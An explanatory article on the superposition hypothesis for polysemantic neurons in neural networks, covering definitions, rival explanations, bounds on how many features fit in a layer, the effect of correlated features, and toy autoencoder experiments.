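# Superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons, and whether it holds when features are correlated

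## Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Researchers keep finding that many neurons in artificial neural networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is a proposed explanation, in which a layer stores more properties of its input than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons. The idea has shaped mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs, for most of the 2020s. The standard argument for superposition assumes that the properties are rare and independent of one another, but real properties are not independent. For example, a page that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. It is an open question whether the explanation still holds when properties are correlated. In late 2026, researchers at the AI startup Goodfire raised a more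 basic question when they argued that most neurons are not polysemantic in the first place.

### Neurons, features and directions

A neuron in these networks computes one number by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applying a simple nonlinear function. The standard choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For any input, the outputs of a layer's *m* neurons are the coordinates of a point in an *m*-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. This space is the layer's activation space, and *m* is the layer's width.

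A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "is in French" or "contains a dog". Some features have a neuron of their own. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that fire for curves at one orientation and gradually stop as the curve turns. Another neuron in the network, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these have no common element that explains the neuron's responses. They based this on feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image step by step until it makes a neuron fire strongly. The images for 4e:55 contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

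A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated features. Whether features count as unrelated is a matter of judgement. For example, InceptionV1 has neurons that fire for dog heads facing either left or right, and Olah and colleagues count this as one concept with two cases. Polysemantic neurons cause problems mainly by making connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine those separately.

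Features need not line up with neurons at all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treated each feature as a direction in activation space: a vector that the network adds to the layer's activity when the feature is present, multiplied by the feature's value. With *d* features, values $f_1, \dots, f_d$ and directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$, the activity of the layer is

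$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d.$$

A neuron has a single meaning in the special case where one $w_i$ points exactly along that neuron's axis and no other direction has a component there. Some early evidence that models represent features as directions came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

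The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and used the last, roughly that a feature is anything to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. This definition partly assumes their conclusion, because it describes what a small network represents by reference to a larger one in which no features share a neuron.

### The hypothesis

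An *m*-dimensional space has at most *m* mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost-orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with *m*. The superposition hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues stated it, is that networks use this to store more features than they have neurons, along almost-orthogonal directions. Because there are then more feature directions than neurons, most directions must involve several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several features. These features can be unrelated, such as cat faces and car fronts.

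The idea had forerunners. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 proof by Arora and colleagues that, under a certain model of how text is generated, the vector of a word with several senses is approximately a sum of one vector per sense, weighted by how often each sense occurs. In 2020, Olah and colleagues introduced the name "superposition" for a car feature that appeared to be spread over neurons responding mainly to dogs.

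Packing features this way causes interference. Suppose two feature directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.2. (The inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results; it is zero when they are at right angles.) If the first feature is present with value 1 and the second is absent, a readout along the second direction still gives 0.2, as though the second feature were weakly present. The argument for superposition depends on this interference being low, which it might be for two reasons. Sparse features, meaning features absent from most inputs, are seldom active together, so they interfere little on most inputs. A ReLU with a small negative offset can also remove remaining interference. With an offset of −0.2, the false reading of 0.2 becomes zero, while a true reading of 1 shrinks only to 0.8. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a small network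 may be noisily simulating a much larger, sparser one, and they produced superposition in toy autoencoders, small networks that squeeze known features through a narrow layer and try to reconstruct them.

Olah and colleagues noted in 2020 that their version of the scheme works as long as cars and dogs do not appear in the same image. How often that condition fails depends on whether the features are correlated. Let each feature be present with probability *p*, and let *q* be the probability that two given features are both present. If the features are independent, $q = p^2$, so with *p* = 0.01 a given pair occurs together in one input out of 10,000. If they tend to occur together, *q* can approach *p*, or one input in 100. Two such features then interfere routinely, and the simple argument no longer shows that this interference does little harm.

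### What counts as superposition

Elhage and colleagues used the word loosely, for any case of "more features than dimensions". A stricter definition comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They call a set of features superposed if it meets two conditions. The first is interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other. The second is recoverability: some decoder, a rule that estimates feature values from the layer's activity, recovers every feature in the set to a chosen accuracy. They score accuracy feature by feature,

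$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)},$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the decoder's estimate. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than guessing the feature's average every time. The definition asks for $R_i^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$, so a tolerance of ε = 0.1 requires a score of at least 0.9 on every feature. The decoder can be of any kind. Where a linear one is good enough, one that only takes weighted sums and adds a constant, Prieto and colleagues speak of linear superposition, and otherwise of non-linear superposition.

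Neither condition depends on how many features the layer holds, so a layer of a thousand neurons with only two slightly overlapping features would qualify. Shi and colleagues therefore add the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that meet both conditions together, divided by the width *m*. The hypothesis needs a packing degree above 1, which no set of orthogonal directions can achieve. Superposition in the full sense means that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap.

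Correlation makes even the packing degree hard to interpret. If two features always have the same value, one direction can represent both, so their overlap is total and a linear decoder can read each of them perfectly from a single dimension. Both conditions hold and the packing degree is 2, but the layer carries only one number's worth of information. Real features fall somewhere between this case and independence, so a high packing degree means little unless we know how well the features predict each other.

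Neurons can also look thoroughly mixed when no directions overlap. The simplest case, which Shi and colleagues use, has two neurons and two features, with each feature on its own axis. Turn both directions by 45 degrees. The first feature's direction becomes $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and the second's becomes $(-1, 1)/\sqrt2$, so the two neurons now output

$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

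Both neurons respond to both features, but the inner product of the two feature directions is still zero. The features can be recovered exactly, as $f_1 = (n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt2$ and $f_2 = (n_2 - n_1)/\sqrt2$. The interference condition fails, so these neurons are polysemantic without superposition. A rotation can make neurons polysemantic by changing how the features line up with the neuron axes, but it doesn't change the angles between feature directions, which determine whether there is superposition.

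The task itself can also make neurons appear polysemantic. A network that has to multiply two numbers can use the identity $xy = \tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big]$, with some neurons approximating the first square and others the second. Each of those neurons responds to both *x* and *y*. The problem has only two quantities, and neurons computing these squares would still respond to both if the network had more neurons.

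### Rival explanations

Rotated axes can produce polysemantic neurons even when a model has room for every feature. Random starting weights can too, by putting two features on the same neuron, where they stay if nothing in training separates them. This explains how Shi and colleagues can report polysemantic units in models with spare capacity.

A feature may also not be a single direction, in which case the picture of features as overlapping directions is wrong. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector, a vector that researchers add to a layer's activity to change a model's behaviour, and got four different behaviours by adding it at four strengths. This should not happen if the vector's direction represents one concept and its length represents the intensity of that concept. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes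 a model of a moving car in which a straight path between the representations of two positions passes through states that produce garbage output. A neuron that responds to one part of such a curved representation might well look polysemantic to someone searching for single directions.

A neuron that seems polysemantic may instead represent one concept that is broader than our label for it. Cammarata, who helped present the cat-and-car neuron in 2020, makes this the main argument of the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is natural, but somebody who saw only the end state would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata now interprets the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, in a similar way. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises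 an article in MIT Technology Review, the new claim is that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. This contradicts the 2020 interpretation and is easy to test in principle, since a bare V without fur or chrome should activate the neuron. Chris Potts of Stanford, quoted in the same coverage, thinks the essay is little more than a hunch.

The last rival explanation is that neurons look polysemantic because the tools for studying them are weak. Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the inputs that make it fire most strongly. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which random directions in activation space gave coherent-looking patterns about as often as trained neurons did. The method therefore gives little evidence about why a neuron responds to what it does, whether the neuron looks clean or mixed. Cammarata attributes much of the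 apparent chaos in InceptionV1's late layers to poor tools and faults in the network's architecture.

Rotation, training noise and shortage of capacity could each explain different polysemantic neurons, or together explain the same one. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

### Two places to look, and a tool for looking

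In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the question comes up in two places, the MLPs and the residual stream. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing a feed-forward part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neurons" to mean the MLP's hidden units. The residual stream is the shared vector that all the blocks read from and write to. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special, and Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. Word embeddings have no such axes, because one can multiply them by any invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that follow, and have the same model in different coordinates. The same reasoning largely applies to the residual stream, so a polysemantic coordinate there needs no explanation.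 Superposition in the residual stream depends only on how many features it holds and the angles between them.

Whether superposition occurs may well depend on the part of the transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like superposition does occur in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Linsefors doubts that it also occurs among MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

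If features lie in superposition, examining neurons one at a time will not find them. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the recorded activity of a layer. For each activity vector, it computes a long list of numbers, typically many more than *m* and nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions, each weighted by its number on the list. Training favours accurate rebuilding and sums with few terms. Ideally, each learned direction corresponds to one feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders can split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into parts with more uniform meanings. This result is consistent with superposition, but also with a rotation, because a sparse autoencoder can find tilted orthogonal directions just as well as overlapping ones.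 The length of the list is not evidence of superposition either, because the researcher chooses it before training.

Much practical work depends on whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that most interpretability tools now build on learned features or on directions in the residual stream, and few on neurons. They trace this to three findings: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from one layer to the next, and some computations, such as the recall of facts, seem to involve many neurons at once. Learned features might not fully solve the problem either. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would still run through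 the narrow residual stream. Two features that never appear together could then have a large weight between them, which would look like a working part of the model but do nothing useful.

### Four tests

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder estimates the feature better than a guess made without looking at the layer. At the highest, an account in terms of features predicts the network's internal activity and output in hypothetical cases that weren't used to fit the account. They warn that success on one level does not guarantee success on another. The same caution applies to superposition, which explains a particular layer's polysemantic neurons only if four things are true of that layer.

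1. The feature directions overlap. Showing this takes an estimate of the directions themselves. The responses of neurons are not enough, because a rotation produces the same responses with no overlap.

2. More features are recoverable than the layer has dimensions. Any such count has to come with the accuracy demanded, the kind of decoder, and the extent to which the features are correlated. When a linear decoder fails, the features may still be there for a nonlinear one.

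3. Later layers use the features. A researcher's decoder can extract information that the rest of the network ignores, so the evidence has to come from intervention: change one feature's value inside the layer and check that the later computation changes as predicted. This is the point on which Cammarata attacks the car circuit of 2020, arguing that nothing downstream reads a car out of those dog neurons.

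4. Shortage of room causes the sharing. If a wider layer learns the same task from the same data, unrelated features should separate, and in a narrower layer more of them should merge. Cammarata predicts something else for the narrow case, namely coarser neurons, such as one car neuron that covers many kinds of car. Mixing that persists in a layer with plenty of spare neurons would point towards an accident of training or one of the other rivals.

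## Theory of how many features fit, and what correlation changes

The number of features that fit into a layer depends on the decoder, the accuracy required of it and how many features are active at once. The mathematics favours superposition when features are sparse and independent. Correlation makes overlapping features interfere more often, but it also lets a decoder use one feature as evidence for another.

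### Signal and interference

Suppose a linear decoder estimates feature *i* by taking the inner product of the layer's activity *h* with a readout direction $v_i$. Since *h* is a sum of feature directions, the estimate splits into two parts:

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Let *M* be the *d*-by-*d* matrix with entries $v_i \cdot w_j$. The decoder recovers every input exactly only if *M* is the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is impossible when there are more features than dimensions (*d* > *m*). The decoder's input has only *m* dimensions, so the rank of *M* (the number of independent directions in its output) is at most *m*, while *I* has rank *d*.

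Overlapping feature directions do not always interfere. For example, $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ overlap by 0.6, but the readouts $v_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1.25)$ recover both features exactly, because each is at right angles to the other feature's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) constructs layers in which all the feature directions point almost the same way and each readout is almost at right angles to its own feature, yet a linear decoder still works. Such layers need long vectors, which would amplify any noise. The paper also shows that if all directions and readouts have length 1, then as the permitted error shrinks to zero, each readout lines up with its feature and the feature directions become orthogonal. Overlap between two feature directions is therefore weak evidence of interference unless we also know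 how the next layer reads them.

### The least possible overlap

A classical argument, which Shi and colleagues set out, gives the minimum overlap for *d* directions of length 1. Let *W* be the matrix with the feature directions as its columns, and let $G = W^\top W$ hold all their inner products. The diagonal entries of *G* are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to *d*. At most *m* of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The squares of all the entries of *G* add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the *m* eigenvalues are equal. Each is then *d*/*m*, and their squares add up to $d^2/m$. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution, *d*, leaves

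$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d^2}{m} - d = \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane reach this minimum. Each overlap is −1/2, which squares to 1/4, so the six ordered pairs sum to 1.5. The formula gives the same value with *d* = 3 and *m* = 2.

There are *d*(*d* − 1) ordered pairs, and at least one of them must have a squared overlap no smaller than the average. This gives the Welch bound,

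$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}} .$$

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.03. Adding features barely raises this minimum, which never exceeds $1/\sqrt{m}$ in $m$ dimensions, or 0.032 here. Random directions are nearly optimal on average, with a mean squared overlap of 0.001 against a minimum of 0.0009. Their largest overlap can be further from its minimum, but a bound from Garg and colleagues still puts it below about 0.21 with 99% probability.

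An overlap of 0.03 is harmless by itself, but many active features can interfere with the same readout. If 20 active features each contribute 0.03 with the same sign, the false reading is 0.6, which is hard to tell from a real feature. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total is about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.03$, or 0.13. Much of the disagreement about how many features fit is over which of these two cases a theorem has to cover.

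### One linear map against sparse optimization

Garg and colleagues study the worst case, where one fixed linear decoder must estimate each of *d* features to within ε on every input with at most *k* active features and values between −1 and 1. A layer width of order $k^2 \log d / \varepsilon^2$ is enough. The proof uses feature directions whose pairwise overlaps are all below ε/*k*, so the overlaps from *k* active features add up to at most ε.

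They also prove that no other choice of directions and readouts does much better. The width must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k}.$$

The proof starts from Noga Alon's theorem that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. Since *M* has rank at most *m*, if the layer is too narrow, some off-diagonal entries of *M* must exceed ε/*k* in magnitude. Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of about *d*/(4*k*) features and find such an entry in each group. A counting theorem about graphs then shows that at least 2*k* features interfere this strongly with a single other feature. At least *k* of them interfere with the same sign, so an input that contains exactly *k* of those pushes the error past ε.

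The lower bound applies only when the total number of features far exceeds the number active at once. The condition is $\varepsilon > \sqrt{5k^3/d}$, so 20 active features and a tolerance of 0.5 require more than 160,000 features in total. For features that are either present or absent, Garg and colleagues prove the same growth for any decoder that applies an increasing function to a linear readout, including an offset followed by a ReLU. A ReLU can still improve average accuracy a great deal, because this theorem is about the worst input.

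A decoder that uses sparse optimization needs much less width than a single linear map. For each input, it finds the list of feature values that would produce the observed activity and whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, show that a width of order $k \log(d/k)$ is enough to recover every input with *k* active features exactly. Doubling *k* then somewhat less than doubles the required width, whereas it roughly quadruples the width needed for a single linear map. The guarantee requires that the decoder know the feature directions, and finding these is a separate problem in a trained network. It also requires that the directions nearly preserve the length of every sparse combination of features. The three directions at 120 degrees fail the second condition because the activity is zero both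 when all three features are present with equal values and when none are, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

The quadratic cost belongs to the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of *k* active features, draws the directions at random and asks only for success with probability 1 − δ. Without noise, the required width is then

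$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta},$$

which is linear in *k*. The difference is large in practice. Take 10,000 features, 20 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. Vompa's formula asks for about 2,300 dimensions. The construction behind the worst-case guarantee asks for about 74,000, more than it would take to give every feature its own dimension. In Vompa's simulations, with up to 24 active features and 4,096 features in all, a more precise version of the estimate closely matched the observed failure rates once failures were rare.

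Both papers support the hypothesis on storage, since the number of features can grow exponentially with the width if the number of active features, *k*, is fixed. But Elhage and colleagues point out that *k* grows as features are added, because an input contains about *pd* active features if each of *d* features is present with probability *p*. The compressed-sensing bound then requires a width of order $d\,p \log(1/p)$, so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width. Ignoring constants, that allows about 22 features per dimension at *p* = 0.01 and about 145 at *p* = 0.001. The next layer also could not read all of them separately, because each of its neurons takes only one weighted sum.

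These guarantees don't require the features to be independent. They hold for whichever features are active, so correlation matters mainly through its effect on how many are active, which can be large. With 10,000 independent features at *p* = 0.001, an input contains 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If every pair occurs together twice as often as chance predicts, the average stays at 10 but the standard deviation rises to more than 10. Some inputs then contain far more features than average, and a layer with enough room for the typical input may fail on them. Correlation also makes the same combinations recur. Vompa's guarantee leaves a small chance that the random directions work badly for a given combination, and with correlated features one such combination could cause failures on many inputs. Unlike random assignment, training could adjust the directions to protect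 the common combinations.

### How the covariance decides what overlap costs

Average error depends directly on how the features vary together. Let the linear decoder add a constant, so that only departures from the average matter, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. The expected squared error, summed over all features, is

$$\mathrm{tr}\big((M - I)\,\Sigma\,(M - I)^\top\big),$$

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. With two features of equal variance σ² and covariance *c*, the error on the first is $a f_1 + b f_2$, where *a* is $M_{11} - 1$ and *b* is $M_{12}$. Its expected square is

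$$(a^2 + b^2)\,\sigma^2 + 2ab\,c .$$

If the features are uncorrelated, *c* is zero and any overlap in the readout increases the loss. If *c* is positive, a negative *a* and a positive *b* partly cancel. The decoder then gives the feature too little weight, and the weight on its partner partly compensates.

The matrix *M* has rank at most *m*. For uncorrelated features of equal variance σ², the closest such matrix to the identity leaves an error of (*d* − *m*)σ². A layer could achieve the same error by giving *m* features a dimension each and guessing the average for the rest. Elhage and colleagues conclude that a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. Superposition of uncorrelated features therefore requires a nonlinear decoder.

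In general, the lowest possible linear error is the sum of the *d* − *m* smallest eigenvalues of Σ. Principal component analysis (PCA) achieves it by keeping the *m* directions along which the features vary most. If Σ has rank at most *m*, the remaining eigenvalues are zero and so is the error, however much the feature directions overlap. Prieto and colleagues show that in this case, if each feature is written and read along the same direction, the interference equals $(1 - \|w_i\|^2) f_i$, the part of the feature that the signal term leaves out. The simplest example is two features that always have the same value, both written along a single dimension with weight $1/\sqrt2$. The readout of the first is $\tfrac12 f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2$, which equals $f_1$, and half of it is interference. Prieto and colleagues call such interference constructive and report it in trained autoencoders. The squared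 weights of the PCA solution add up to *m*, compared with roughly *d* when every feature keeps a direction of length 1, so the solution incurs a smaller penalty under weight decay, which penalises large weights during training.

Real covariance matrices are at best close to low rank, and the error of a linear code depends heavily on how close. Suppose that 10,000 features form 1,000 groups of ten, with correlation ρ between features in the same group and none between groups. The best linear code in 1,000 dimensions stores one number per group, in effect the group's average, so it could represent that the topic is music but often not which band. Its error is 9,000(1 − ρ)σ² out of a total variance of 10,000σ². Even with ρ = 0.5, which is a strong correlation for rare features, the average $R^2$ is only 0.55, and reaching 0.9 requires a correlation of about 0.89.

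### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, two features in a one-dimensional layer, shows both effects of correlation. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and both are 1 with probability *q*, so exactly one is 1 with probability 2(*p* − *q*). The loss is the expected squared error, summed over the two features. Shi and colleagues work out the independent case, $q = p^2$, and the calculation extends easily to other values of *q*.

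Dropping one feature means storing $h = f_1$ and always reading the other as 0. The error is 1 whenever the second feature is present, so the expected error is $p$.

If two features are stored in opposite directions, the stored value is $h = f_1 - f_2$, and the decoder computes ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If only the first feature is present, *h* is 1 and the decoder correctly returns 1 and 0. If only the second is present, *h* is −1 and it correctly returns 0 and 1. When both are present they cancel, so *h* is 0 and the decoder misses both. This error of 2 occurs with probability *q*, so the expected error is 2*q*.

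When two features share a direction, the model stores $h = f_1 + f_2$ and decodes each feature as *h*/2. This is correct when both features are present or both are absent. When only one is present, which happens with probability 2(*p* − *q*), both are decoded as 1/2, and the squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The expected squared error is therefore *p* − *q*. The covariance formula gives the same result. With *a* = −1/2 and *b* = 1/2, each feature contributes an error of (σ² − *c*)/2, for a total of σ² − *c*. Substituting $\sigma^2 = p - p^2$ and $c = q - p^2$ gives *p* − *q*.

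Opposite directions win when 2*q* is less than *p* − *q*, that is, when *q* is below *p*/3. Above that, a shared direction wins. With *p* = 0.1 the costs are:

| *q* | Correlation | Drop one feature | Opposite directions, ReLU | Shared direction, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.033 | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In the first row, where the features are independent, giving them opposite directions produces four fifths less error than dropping one. By the third row that advantage is gone, and it is best to point both features the same way. The decoders are simple but close to the best available. For a shared direction, halving *h* is optimal even among nonlinear decoders. For opposite directions, a decoder could do slightly better by treating *h* = 0 as a small chance that both features are present, which moves the crossover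 at *p* = 0.1 from 0.033 to about 0.034.

The rule also covers features that are independent but common. With $q = p^2$, a shared direction is better once *p* exceeds 1/3. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found something similar in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. In an exact calculation for two uncorrelated features in one dimension, the best weights were both about $1/\sqrt2$ when the features were common and equally important. These weights add the features and halve the result. McGrath's model had no offsets, so it could not output a feature's average. If it could, a shared direction would be no better than dropping a feature when the two are independent.

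The example assumes directions of length 1. Without that limit, the layer could store $h = f_1 + 2f_2$, which takes a different value for each of the four combinations, and a flexible enough decoder would make no errors. More features could be added with weights 4, 8 and so on. A single ReLU per feature could not decode this, since the first feature alternates between absent and present as *h* rises. As Shi and colleagues note, width limits the number of distinguishable messages only if precision is also limited. Any claim about how many features fit therefore has to assume a limit on either the decoder or the precision.

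### Linear and non-linear superposition

The two winning arrangements illustrate linear superposition, where a linear decoder can reach $R_i^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$, and nonlinear superposition, where only a nonlinear decoder can.

Superposition that stores two features in opposite directions is the non-linear kind. If the features have correlation ρ, the best linear decoder scores (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0.5 for independent features however rare they are. The ReLU decoder scores $1 - q/(p(1-p))$, which is 0.99 for independent features with *p* = 0.01. A researcher who tested such a layer with only a linear decoder would wrongly conclude that it had half lost both features.

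Two features that share a direction are in linear superposition if their correlation ρ is high enough. The best linear score is (1 + ρ)/2, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires a correlation of at least 0.8. At *p* = 0.1, when one feature is present, the other must then be present at least 82% of the time.

At the same tolerance, opposite directions work only if *q* is below about 0.009, a limit that even independent features with *p* = 0.1 just miss. For any *q* between that limit and 0.082, no decoder recovers both features from one dimension with directions of length 1. Moderate correlation is thus the hardest case for this small layer. Rarer features can occur together more often relative to chance, because opposite directions work as long as the second feature is present in less than roughly a fraction ε of the cases where the first one is. At *p* = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the two features can occur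 together almost ten times as often as they would by chance. The standard argument for superposition therefore does not need strict independence, but it fails for pairs like December and Christmas if they share a dimension in this way.

### Whether low-rank data need superposition at all

An obvious objection to counting the linear kind as superposition is that nothing needs compressing if the covariance matrix has rank *m* or less. The data then vary in at most *m* dimensions, so a layer of width *m* can represent all of that variation.

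Suppose a layer represents "cat", "dog" and "pet", cats and dogs are the only pets, and no image contains both. Then "pet" is always the sum of the other two. Give "cat" the direction (1, 0), "dog" the direction (0, 1) and "pet" the direction (1, 1). A linear decoder recovers all three exactly, with "cat" as $(2h_1 - h_2)/3$, "dog" as $(2h_2 - h_1)/3$ and "pet" as $(h_1 + h_2)/3$. This meets the definition of superposition, with a packing degree of 1.5, because each feature overlaps at least one other and three features are recoverable from two dimensions. But the layer could instead represent only "cat" and "dog", on separate axes, and a later layer could add them to get "pet".

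Shi and colleagues propose measuring this by a code's superposition benefit, which is how much lower its error is than that of the best orthogonal code of the same width, when each has the best decoder of a chosen kind. With linear decoders, the benefit is zero whenever the rank of Σ is at most *m*, because some *m* features then determine all the others by weighted sums, and storing just those *m* on orthogonal axes loses nothing. So the objection is correct for data of exactly low rank.

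It is only partly correct for data that are close to low rank. In the two-feature example, an orthogonal code stores the first feature and estimates the second from it, with an error of σ²(1 − ρ²). The shared direction has an error of σ²(1 − ρ). Sharing therefore reduces the error by ρ(1 − ρ)σ², which is zero when the features are independent or identical and positive in between. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.05, the error is 0.05 for sharing and 0.072 for the orthogonal code. Linear superposition therefore provides real compression when features are related but don't determine each other, though the benefit is modest.

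The benefit also depends on the correlations staying as they were in training. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that interference stops lining up with the signal when new data have different correlations. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", a combination that a network can recover only if it doesn't rely on the words that usually appear with either one. A layer that relies on constructive interference would tend to underestimate the Christmas feature in such a sentence, whereas storing features in opposite directions under a ReLU causes errors only for the pairs that share a dimension.

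Elhage and colleagues treat PCA and superposition as complementary strategies, while Prieto and colleagues count PCA as a form of superposition. The difference is partly terminological, but it affects what the hypothesis can explain. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for features to share dimensions. Features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" may share them because they rarely occur together, which saves space. The days of the week may share them because the relations among the days are worth representing. Linear superposition explains why a layer would overlap features that occur together, so by itself it is a poor explanation for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. To explain such neurons, the superposition hypothesis still needs features that rarely occur together and a nonlinear decoder to separate them.

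## Experiments on small networks with too few neurons, and with enough

The mathematics shows which arrangements of features could work, but not which ones training finds. Researchers study this by using artificial data, with features they choose, to train networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. Polysemantic neurons appear both in networks with fewer dimensions than features and in networks with more neurons than they need.

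### The toy autoencoder

The toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues has a single weight matrix *W* with *m* rows and *d* columns, one column per feature. It compresses the feature values *f* into the *m* numbers *Wf*, multiplies these by the transposed matrix, adds an offset to each output and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the average of

$$\big\| f - \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b) \big\|^2 .$$

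Because the same matrix compresses and reconstructs, the column $w_i$ is both the direction that stores feature *i* and the direction that reads it.

Each feature in the data is 0 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. The experimenters can make the features sparser by lowering *p*. They can also multiply the squared error on feature *i* by an importance $I_i$, so that errors on some features increase the loss more than equal errors on others.

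In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A linear version, without the ReLU, gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other 15. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always present. As *p* fell, the ReLU version began to store extra features in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, and at high sparsity all of them did. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

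A network with five features and two dimensions is small enough to draw. With *p* = 1, the two most important features lie at right angles and the other three have no direction. At *p* = 0.2, the four most important features form two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing opposite ways along one line, and the fifth has no direction. At *p* = 0.1, all five features have directions, which point to the corners of a pentagon.

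The ReLU makes the difference because it removes negative interference. Suppose that only feature *i* is present, with value 1, and that all features are equally important. The loss is then

$$\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2 .$$

When one feature is present, the network can falsely read an absent feature whose direction overlaps with it. If the two directions have a negative inner product, the false reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the overlap causes no error unless both features appear together. In the linear version, a negative overlap causes as much error as a positive one of the same size.

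Positive overlaps are harder to remove. Neighbouring directions of length 1 in a pentagon have an overlap of 0.31. An offset of −0.45, with directions of squared length 1.45, would cancel the false reading from a neighbour with value 1 and still read a true 1 correctly, but a feature with value 0.5 would read as 0.28. The trained pentagons had only a slight negative offset, which leaves some interference but distorts the values less.

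### When sharing a dimension pays

Elhage and colleagues studied networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance *I* of the second from 0.1 to 10, varied *p* from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. The resulting phase diagram has three regions with sharp boundaries, in which the second feature is absent, has the dimension to itself, or shares it with the first feature in opposite directions.

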